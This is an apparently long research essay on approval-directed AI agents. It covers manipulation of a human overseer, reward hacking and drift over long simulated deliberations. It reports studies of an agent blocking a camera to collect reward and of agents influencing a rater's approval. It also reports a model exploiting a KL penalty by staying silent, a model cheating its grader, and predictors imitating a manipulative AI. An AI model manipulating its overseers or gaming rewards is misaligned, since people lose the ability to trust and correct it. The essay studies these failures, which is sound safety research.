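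Christiano replied that this would happen only if Arthur searched over whole sequences and Hugh approved each one as a unit. A search over individual actions would just find ones that lead Hugh to approve. He added that the harm would come from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out.

The first reply is stronger when actions are small. Picking one action out of 10,000 provides about 13 bits of choice, the same as picking one word from a vocabulary of 10,000, which leaves very little room for manipulation. Picking from every possible 500-word plan provides thousands of bits, enough to write something extraordinarily persuasive. But a single action might be sending a 500-word email, in which case searching over individual actions offers no protection. Christiano acknowledged that even a simple process for generating actions will find some that Hugh misjudges if it searches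 far enough. He thought Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the actions.

His second reply is only partly reassuring. Nothing in the search favours harmful plans, but once a plan's description has manipulated Hugh, his approval is no longer evidence that the plan is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues compared an agent that plans many steps ahead with one that considers only the current step in a small grid world. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent that plans ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. The agent that considers only the current step, guided by approval, pushes in a single box as intended. It has no reason to block the camera, because doing so earns points only later.

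Such an agent can still exploit its overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

The manipulated Hugh has different aims, at least until he has turned the dial. The copy was perfect, and the same description would have manipulated the real Hugh, so these aims are not distorted in the sense used so far.

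### When "an AI wrote this" is the better explanation

Some unfamiliar inputs could lead a predictor to model someone other than Hugh. This could happen if Arthur's predictor is a language model that writes out Hugh's deliberation before giving his rating. Such a model continues a text based on what probably produced it, and the label "Hugh's notes" is only one piece of evidence of its source.

Suppose the prompt contains notes that Hugh supposedly wrote in four hours, which analyse 300 court cases without a single mistake. The model initially gives a 1% chance that an AI wrote any text with this label. It estimates that an AI would produce notes this good one time in 10, and Hugh one time in 100,000. The odds in favour of an AI are then:

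(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 101 to 1

The model will therefore continue the notes as an AI would, and the final rating will be that AI's. The model is still predicting as it was trained to, but the prompt has changed whose judgement it predicts.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of GPT-3.5 that was asked to write an article entitled "The future of AI" and ended it with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." When authorship came up at the start instead, the model named the author as Sophia. This suggests that the model used the article's style as evidence of who had written it, though later training may also have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

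They expect the problem to grow as AI systems write more of the text that models learn from and surpass people at more tasks. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by a great human player in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Asking a model about the future or feeding its own output back to it also makes an AI author more likely.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor could imitate a powerful AI that aims to manipulate its readers. The training data need not include any text by such an AI, because the model only has to treat such an AI as possible. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best impression of a malign superintelligence, whose advice nobody should trust.

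They consider eight possible fixes and find a weakness in each:

| Proposed fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Accept only outputs that a machine can verify, such as formal proofs | Few useful outputs can take this form |
| Describe a world where powerful AI is unlikely, for example after a disaster destroys chip factories | The model may suspect that a powerful AI already exists and faked the evidence |
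| Train on old data and predict only the past | Developers lose recent data and can ask about less |
| Describe a world where any powerful AI is probably safe | Developers must already know roughly how to build a safe one |
| Ask the model itself what prompt to use | A predicted AI might write that answer too |
| Divide the work into many short, separate predictions | Each prediction adds another chance of an AI author |
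| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may slip through, and an AI could influence what people write |
| Ask only for work that humans could plausibly produce | This gives up any ability beyond that level |

The weakness of the second fix limits all prompting of this kind. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake any evidence. If developers describe a situation less likely than that to arise naturally, the superintelligence becomes the better explanation.

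Asking for less suits Arthur best, because he needs only one person's rating after a few hours of thought. But the hypothetical Hugh has assistants and powerful computers, and each makes it more plausible that an AI wrote the deliberation. Other possible authors matter much less for a narrower predictor trained only to output Hugh's numbers. The evidence is also thin, since it is mainly a remark that one old model generated about its own article.

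Still, an unfamiliar question most clearly produces a reasoner with different aims when it leads the model to predict an AI author instead of Hugh. An odd prompt might lead a simulated Hugh to suspect that he is a simulation, but he would start from something like Hugh's values, which a predicted AI author need not share at all.

### Why staying close to an imitation may not help

A natural response to these problems is to keep Arthur's actions close to what Hugh would do. Similarly, when developers train language models with rewards, they often penalize the model for departing from a base model that predicts human text, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty is large if the trained model often does something the base model almost never does.

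Cohen and colleagues show why keeping an agent close to a base model can fail when that model only imitates the person developers trust. Suppose that person, Hugh, never threatens suppliers, but the imitation does so 1% of the time. By the usual measure of how well an imitation fits a person, it is only 0.01 nats from Hugh (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from Hugh, because it sometimes does what he never does. An agent that makes a threat at every opportunity diverges from the imitation by only ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, each time.

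The new behaviour can take much less information to describe if it follows a simple pattern. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which spreads its belief over every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each explanation of Hugh, there is another that agrees with it until some event happens for the first time, and afterwards predicts that Hugh will do whatever earns the most reward. No amount of data from before that event can distinguish the two. The second gets less weight only because it takes longer to describe.

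Their theorem says that once such an event happens, an agent can pursue nearly the maximum reward at a limited total cost in KL divergence:

total cost ≤ K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The target is a number that sets how good a plan the program looks for, and d is a small constant. If the right-hand side is 30 bits, the agent's total penalty over the rest of its existence is at most about 21 nats, however many actions it takes. It can imitate Hugh faithfully until something new happens, then incur the whole penalty when it switches to other behavior.

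More training data barely helps. As the data grows, it covers more events, so the simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Measuring distance by total variation, which compares probabilities by subtraction, would be worse. Even if the imitation of Hugh is perfect, an agent limited this way takes an action more often than the imitation does only if that action maximizes the reward.

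### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and the unmodified model wrote the student's lines. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent could depart from the unmodified model by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

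In the paper's transcripts, the agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Silence let the agent fit many of these replies into one conversation. The agent used much of its 20 nats at the start. After that, silence was the natural continuation and used almost none. The agent with 10 nats did the same less reliably.

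A departure of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of teachers. Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose the unmodified teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

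The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The base model did not rule out silence, a simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this. The experiment did not test the theory's further claim that the best way to earn reward is generally simple. The ideal imitator in the theorem also cannot be computed, although Cohen and colleagues take it as a warning about increasingly careful and open-minded predictors.

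A fixed habit would explain the silent teacher's behaviour, so the teacher needed no aim of its own. In the theorem, however, the imitator gives significant weight to a version of Hugh who starts maximizing reward, and the agent behaves as that version would.

### What this means for Arthur

Arthur would have this problem if he sampled drafts of an email from an imitation of Hugh and sent the one with the highest predicted rating. The KL divergence between the best of N drafts and a single draft is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8.2 nats for 10,000 drafts. So one email could depart from the imitation almost as far as the 10-nat teacher did in a whole conversation.

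Averaging gives the ratings themselves some protection. If the predictor gives a strange version of Hugh a weight of one in a million, that version can change an expected rating by at most a millionth, because ratings lie between 0 and 1. The protection is weaker on new questions if several versions fit all the past data and the strange ones have substantial weight.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation of Hugh's behavior that remains reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations put the chance of a certain email at 30%, 20% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator uses 0%. Whatever probability is left over across all actions becomes the chance that it asks for help. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, an agent that stays close to this imitator is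 at least as close to Hugh. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to the ratings. Agents trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while agents trained on a pessimistic one did better without the penalty.

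Recent work has found further limits to keeping an agent close to its base model. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that errors among the highest-rated outputs can look harmless while the agent stays close, then ruin its performance as it moves away. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example where even a small departure is harmful, because the reward model most overrates something the base model already does often. A tightly restricted agent's true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04, while its measured reward reached 0.87.

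A strict penalty can also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on programming problems without a penalty cheated its grader in 49.8% of cases. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but the model solved barely more problems than it had before training.

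## How small errors add up over a long simulated deliberation

Hugh reaches his considered rating only after hours of thought. A predictor that reproduces those hours has to predict a first thought, then a second given the first, and so on. Any early error becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

### One wrong thought in a chain

Suppose the simulated Hugh, while considering the supplier's offer, forgets the garden chairs and starts planning how to spend the $40,000 a year it would save. By the twentieth thought he is comparing delivery vans. Each later thought may be a sensible prediction, since a man planning to spend the money may well look at vans. But the real Hugh never reaches that state of mind, and the training data may contain no case of him weighing a contract after forgetting its main risk.

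This is distribution shift again, except that the predictor itself created the unfamiliar input. The departure that builds up this way is accumulated error. If Hugh has a new thought every fifteen seconds, this error can grow over about a thousand steps in four hours of deliberation.

### Growth with the square of the length

Researchers first worked out the mathematics for robots and game-playing programs that copy an expert. Let T be the number of steps and ε the probability that the learner makes a mistake in a situation the expert would reach. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved that under plain imitation:

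J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, so the probability of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. The other arises because, after one mistake, the learner may face unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task and get all of them wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability "to get back on track". The extra cost can't exceed T, so it is at most the smaller of T and T²ε.

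Some tasks really do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It errs with probability ε when it sees the correct previous item. When it works from its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes is:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

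When ε is 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7 in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

Arthur's case is milder in one respect, because he uses only the final rating, so odd thoughts along the way matter only if they change it. The error in the expected rating is therefore at most Tε rather than T²ε. But with ε = 0.001, this bound reaches 1, the whole range of the scale, after a thousand steps. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of a mistake, the simulated Hugh leaves the real Hugh's path in 63% of deliberations of that length, although he may still reach the same rating.

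### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first copies recorded examples. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels every situation the learner reaches with the right action, including situations the expert would never have got into. The learner trains on the old and new examples together and tries again. DAgger worked better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

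The extra cost then grows in proportion to T:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best available model on all the situations the learner has reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small. With u at 3, ε at 0.001 and a thousand steps, the main term is 3, while the upper bound for plain imitation is 1,000. But if some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, which removes the advantage over plain imitation.

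To use DAgger on a simulated deliberation, Hugh would read the notes about delivery vans and write down what he would think next. He might well write that nobody has mentioned the chairs, which is the correction the predictor needs. But the guarantee requires roughly uT rounds, or 3,000 in this example, and reading one four-hour deliberation per round would take Hugh about six working years.

Hugh would also have to notice the mistakes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when an AI agent loses track of its goal, the drift "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", which makes it hard to catch in real time. Hugh could easily miss similar drift in a long chain of reasonable-looking thoughts written in his own style.

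### When plain imitation escapes the penalty

For years, researchers took the quadratic growth to be a basic weakness of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. They studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to what the expert actually did. Developers train language models to predict text in the same way. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

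J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is a reward, so higher is better. R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of models the learner chooses among, and n is the number of complete recordings. The formula does not include the length of the task.

The proof uses the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a sequence, rather than at a single step. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether it is measured on the expert's recordings or on the learner's own attempts. A learner that rarely departs from complete recordings will therefore rarely depart from the expert's behavior when acting on its own. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results on text generation were similar but less clear.

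Arthur meets two of the theorem's conditions. The total reward has a limited range because a rating lies between 0 and 1. A language model also uses the same parameters at every step, so the number of possible models doesn't grow with the length of the task.

The other conditions are much harder to meet for hours of thought. The recordings have to be complete, but Hugh never writes down most of what he thinks in four hours. There is no guarantee that a predictor trained on ten-minute notes will be accurate in the third hour. Even with complete records, choosing among a million models would take about 1,400 four-hour records to bring the error down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is 5,600 hours of recorded thought, and a real network has far more than a million possible settings.

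Hugh also doesn't think the same way every time. For experts who act partly at random, the guaranteed limit on error shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many recordings instead of ten times as many. If every step carries its own reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length of the deliberation.

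Finally, one of the models available to the learner has to match the expert exactly. This condition fails too, because no present-day network can represent Hugh's brain. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that even if some available model is very close to the expert, training by next-token prediction can yield one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to T. They measured error by squared Hellinger distance, another way of comparing probability distributions. A different method avoids this growth in principle, but it needs an impractical amount of computation.

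This growth can occur even when no step influences the next. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts sequences of T ones and zeros. Most sequences are fair coin flips, but one in T consists entirely of ones. A single number controls how far the model leans towards ones, with a strong effect in the rare sequences and a slight effect in the common sequences. With no lean, the model is wrong only about the rare sequences. But each rare sequence gives it T chances to be wrong, so training pushes the lean to its maximum. With T at 1,000, the common sequences the model produces then contain about 50.8% ones, which is eight too many, or half a standard deviation.

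A predictor of Hugh could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that he is furious throughout one deliberation in a thousand, and the network is too simple to keep that mood separate from the others. Training might then make the simulated Hugh slightly too angry in every thought.

Jiang and colleagues also found an efficient method for a simple class of models. Its error grows at most with √T, which is a factor of about 32 for a thousand steps, ignoring constants. They proved that no efficient method that returns a model from this class can do better in general, assuming a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

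### A thousandth of a nat per thought

Since people vary, asking whether each simulated thought is a mistake is less useful than comparing probabilities. KL divergence does this and is easy to add up. The divergence between two chains is the sum of the average divergences at each step, measured along the real person's chain:

total divergence = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

Suppose the simulated Hugh diverges from the real one by 0.001 nats per thought. Ten thoughts then give 0.01 nats, and a thousand give 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality turns these totals into a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ:

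difference in probability ≤ √(total divergence / 2)

The limit is about 0.07 after ten thoughts and 0.71 after a thousand. If the real Hugh would accept the supplier's offer in 20% of such deliberations, the simulated Hugh could accept it in at most 27% of them after ten thoughts and 91% after a thousand. Past 2,000 thoughts the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer restricts how often the simulated Hugh could accept.

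The real effect would come near these upper bounds only if the errors were mostly about whether Hugh accepts, and mostly in the same direction. If the predictor's errors instead concern his choice of words or the order in which he remembers things, the acceptance rate may hardly change. The figure of 0.001 is also invented, and it has to hold on average over the whole deliberation, so a measurement over the first ten minutes would not establish it.

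### Noise, steady pushes and changed standards

Whether accumulated error changes what the simulated Hugh wants depends on the kind of error. In the earlier example, Hugh valued control over his orders at $25,000, and accepting the offer came out $15,000 worse than refusing. Let xₜ be the amount by which the simulated Hugh undervalues control after t thoughts, starting from zero:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b + noise

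Each thought adds a constant error b, always in the same direction, and random noise that is equally likely to go either way. The share of the existing error that carries over to the next thought is a. The table shows the error after a thousand thoughts when each thought adds either a constant $10 or noise that is typically $10 in size.

| Share of error carried over (a) | Steady push only | Typical size with noise only |
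|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1,000 | $71 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $316 |
| 100.2% | $31,900 | $1,155 |

When all the error carries over, noise changes the value of control by only a few hundred dollars. Averaging several runs would reduce the effect further. Such noise makes the simulated Hugh less consistent but rarely gives him a different aim, because he still favours the same things across many decisions.

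A consistent bias, like the digital twins' bias toward technology, is more serious than random errors because averaging doesn't remove it. Someone who finds each argument for new software slightly too convincing will act much like someone who wants new software more.

The bottom row represents errors that change the standard by which the simulated Hugh judges later thoughts. Suppose he wrongly decides, an hour in, that his wariness of suppliers is a silly habit. When he next remembers the garden chairs, he dismisses the memory as more of the same habit, so the error has weakened the evidence that might have corrected it. Even a small push then grows past $15,000, and accepting the offer looks better than refusing. A random slip can start the process too, so noise is not always harmless. (The real Hugh might also change his mind after an hour's thought, but that would not be an error in the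 model.)

A stable character limits how far errors build up, as in the top row. If the simulated Hugh keeps returning to the same memories, or checks his provisional view against decisions he has been happy with, each check removes some of the error. The accumulated error from the steady push then levels off at b/(1 − a), or $1,000, however long he thinks.

But a chain can also settle into the wrong behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises evidence that models gradually stop showing the behaviour a user has asked for and return to their default responses. It adds that this may make them less faithful to characters who break with social expectations. A blunt, suspicious Hugh might slowly turn into a pleasant assistant and stay that way.

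### Copies of systems made of copies

Developers can avoid a very long chain by dividing the work. In the Christiano plan that Yudkowsky criticised in 2018, many imitated people each work for no more than a day and pass messages to one another. The limit was one day partly because nobody could collect enough examples of people thinking for a month. Developers then train a new system to imitate the whole group and build the next group from copies of that system. Errors can still accumulate from one generation of copies to the next.

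Yudkowsky used D for the amount of imperfection in an imitation. A D-imitation copies a person, and a DD-imitation copies a group of D-imitations. Before taking the plan seriously, he wanted reason to believe that both kinds would preserve the original person's goodness. He doubted that a group would be good just because its members were. If decent people each carry out a few steps of a computation that none of them understands, their decency doesn't affect what the computation does.

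He also imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better if it runs for longer. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, run the second network further from that state, and repeat the process. Nothing outside this loop measures whether the play is improving, so the outcome depends on whatever evaluations of play the original network converges to. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, also learned from its own longer searches, but the rules of Go always determined who had won.

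The upper bound on error grows with the number of generations and the number of copies working together. If each generation's probabilities are within 0.05 of those of the system it copies, ten generations can shift them by up to 0.5. If twenty copies work together and each has a 5% chance of departing from what the person would have done, the upper bound on the group's chance of error is 100%.

Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. But since he blamed misalignment on optimization pressures and not on inaccuracy, he thought less able copies need not be less aligned. A clumsy group might fail to finish its task, which he counted as a separate problem. He also accepted that well-meaning members could collectively carry out a harmful optimization. He hoped to settle the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks.

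His reply is strongest if copying errors are mostly random. The digital-twin studies suggest that many are systematic, since twins of very different people shared the same biases. Imitations built on one network would probably share biases too, so they would be poor at correcting one another.

### How far characters drift in conversation

Experiments on language models give some idea of how long a simulated character lasts. In an early study, Li and others (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between copies of LLaMA-2-70B, according to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). The suggested cause was attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the opening instructions as the conversation gets longer.

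In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, drift from their usual Assistant character. They measured drift along an axis they located by having each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

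The drift could have serious effects. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen was cautious at first, but by the time the user mentioned worried relatives, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In a separate test of Qwen, the distance of the first reply from the Assistant persona was moderately correlated with how often the second reply went along with a harmful request.

Yet little of this looks like error building up step by step. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position along the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. Ordinary practical questions could also bring a model back. After a prompt had made Qwen act as a dealer in inside information, a series of requests for explanations returned it to the Assistant range. It then refused about half the time when asked how to get a fake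 passport.

Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, a method meant to prevent drift by stopping activity along the axis from falling below a set level. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious character, with no loss on tests of ability. All three models were tested with reasoning switched off, and none was among the most capable of its time.

A simulated Hugh thinking alone has no user to correct him if he drifts, so conversations between copies of one model may be a closer comparison. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were the same model, the debates started out alike but ended up with style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the speakers had no side to defend. When two different models debated, some influenced their partners more than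 others. Claude Haiku's partners took on its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

In the best-known case, two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, and more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. Anthropic called this pattern "spiritual bliss". The cause remains uncertain, but one proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. If so, feedback would have amplified a consistent bias.

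Longer sessions do not necessarily bring more drift. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) placed 23 models at various points in a real programming session of 1,242 turns and asked them unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it resembled the usual assistant style. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop often appeared at the first point measured and did not grow steadily. Shuffled text from the session had a similar effect, which also counts against gradual accumulation.

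One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly every model tested. Control tests suggested that much of the effect came from the interruption rather than the reminder. Answering "Python" instead of "I don't have preferences" is a change in style, and it could happen without any change in the model's aims.

### Whether agents keep the goals they start with

Experiments on goal drift come closer to measuring aims, because they track how an agent spends money. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles argued for a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. The drift score compares the agent's spending with its spending in a run without that pressure.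 An agent that normally puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal, but only 60% under pressure, scores 0.2.

Over 30 trading quarters, agents told simply to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding to the instruction that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue one goal for a while and then return to another. In this version, they first had to make profits so that they could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-making. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. In general, agents were worse at undoing earlier investments than at choosing new ones.

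To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with one token repeated to the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions explained little of the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with gibberish, drift increased with the number of these messages. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

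Newer models resist pressure better but can still pick up drift from a transcript. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Some others seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered, and after a longer exercise in switching goals only GPT-5.1 did.

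A model's record of its own earlier steps can also keep it pursuing an old goal. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old one, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

This matters for a predictor that writes out Hugh's deliberation, because the opening description of Hugh corresponds to the instructions and the thoughts written so far correspond to the transcript. If a few early thoughts show too little concern for control, the network may treat them as evidence of what this Hugh is like and continue accordingly. But the effect depends on the task. When the agents had to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most recovered fully from the drift they had inherited.

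Very long runs can also fail in a way none of the formulas describe. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, discusses tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses weren't clearly connected to how full the model's context window was, so the length of a deliberation may be a poor guide to when it will go wrong.

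## Why an accurate simulation might also change its values

A simulated Hugh could reproduce every thought the real Hugh would have and still end a long deliberation with different values than he started with, because real people change their minds. This is faithful drift, a change of values that the real person would also undergo if they deliberated that long in those conditions. A more accurate model of Hugh wouldn't prevent it, and comparing the simulation with the real Hugh wouldn't reveal it, since both would change in the same way.

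Christiano worried in his 2014 essay that thinking for a very long time, or finding himself in a thought experiment, might alter his priorities. He might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He was much less worried about what he would say after a few hours at his desk "under completely normal conditions". A few hours of thought are easier to predict and leave less time for unanticipated lines of thinking.

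Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to want wiser overseers over time. He thought this was safe because the overseer's values would stay the same as the overseer changed. If long thought also changes values, each wiser version of Hugh might give Arthur somewhat different aims.

### A goal defined by what a simulated person concludes

The worry was more serious for an earlier and much stranger proposal. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal for an AI system with mathematical precision. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for describing how to find out what is good instead of describing what is good. The proposal has four steps:

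1. Collect data on how one particular person responds to what they see and hear, including brain scans. Define H as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data.
2. Define T, a hypothetical environment where H can use a computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Let H do anything in T for as long as H likes. H could build a pleasant place to live, make copies of itself for company, or simulate worlds like Earth and bring in people from them.
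4. H eventually outputs a number. The AI's goal in the real world is to make this number as high as possible.

The number can depend on the AI's behaviour because H can simulate the AI and judge what it does. The AI only needs to reason about what the output would be, without anyone running the process, much as a mathematician can prove things about a program that is too slow to run.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. In his LessWrong post about the idea, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal made objections easier to state.

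Readers suggested several ways that even an accurate simulation of a person might change its values. One imagined spending the rest of their life in a box to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone's cancer. After ten years they might be mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would first make themselves very comfortable. The reader answered that comfort was also dangerous, because someone might start by creating one attractive companion and end up postponing the question forever. Small early choices about the environment could also have large effects later. Another reader doubted that one person could design a whole society of copies while keeping their own values steady.

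Someone else asked what would happen if the simulated people decided that self-interest was right. They might then direct the AI to serve their own interests instead of those of the people outside the simulation. All of these problems could arise even if the model of the person had no errors.

### Finding out that one is simulated

Christiano himself also pointed out that anyone who found themselves with an apparently infinitely powerful computer would quickly realise their situation was hypothetical. He expected this discovery to change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. He didn't say in which direction, but learning that you are one is an obvious reason to think they matter more.

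In the 2012 proposal, an accurate forecast of H's output must account for this discovery, because the hypothetical situation does contain such a computer. An AI that used a shortcut, without simulating anyone, would still have to forecast what a person who had made the discovery would decide.

A Hugh at an ordinary desk would notice nothing so odd, but he might still suspect that he is simulated if he knows how Arthur works. Arthur compares three drafts for each email, and the real Hugh rates one reply in a thousand. If the approval predictor ran a full deliberation for every draft, there would be 3,000 simulated deliberations for each real one. A Hugh starting a four-hour deliberation about a reply to a supplier could therefore conclude that he is almost certainly simulated. This assumes that the simulations have experiences like his and that he should count each of them equally, and he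 might reject either assumption.

The real Hugh would have the same evidence while rating a reply, so he might reach the same conclusion. If that conclusion changed his rating, it would change the simulated rating in the same way, and Christiano's random checks would find no error. The checks could also miss cases where the simulated Hugh notices something the real one never encounters, such as having no memory of breakfast.

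### Christiano's move to more ordinary people

Christiano later revised the definition, mainly because he thought an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about anything so abstract. A reader had illustrated this in 2012 by imagining that the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we could still say they would probably oppose torture, but the AI couldn't work that out from the definition alone.

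A lesser reason was that the hypothetical people were very unlike real ones and might therefore reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. In the newer version, people live in the real world, protected by their AI, and pass decisions on to later people who also live there. Ideally, nobody in this chain could tell their situation from that of the people who will actually exist, so nobody would think their job was to define an AI's goal.

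A questioner asked how the AI would get the last person's opinion about a choice facing people today. Copying that person into a virtual room and explaining the choice would bring back the original problem. Christiano hoped to ask people only what they wanted for their own future. He admitted that people might realise something in their past had gone badly but keep quiet about it, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future, in which they would never exist. So making the hypothetical people more ordinary removes one reason for their judgement to change, but may give them a reason to answer dishonestly.

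### What philosophers found wrong with ideal judges

Philosophers had already met a similar problem in trying to say what makes a life go well for someone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would be bad for her. Many theories therefore define a person's good by what they would want if they were fully informed. Some add that the informed self should advise the actual person, since the two have different needs. For example, someone going to the cinema should look up the film times, which their fully informed self would already know.

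Arthur's rule is similar, but it uses a Hugh who has thought for hours instead of a fully informed self. However, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable. It starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

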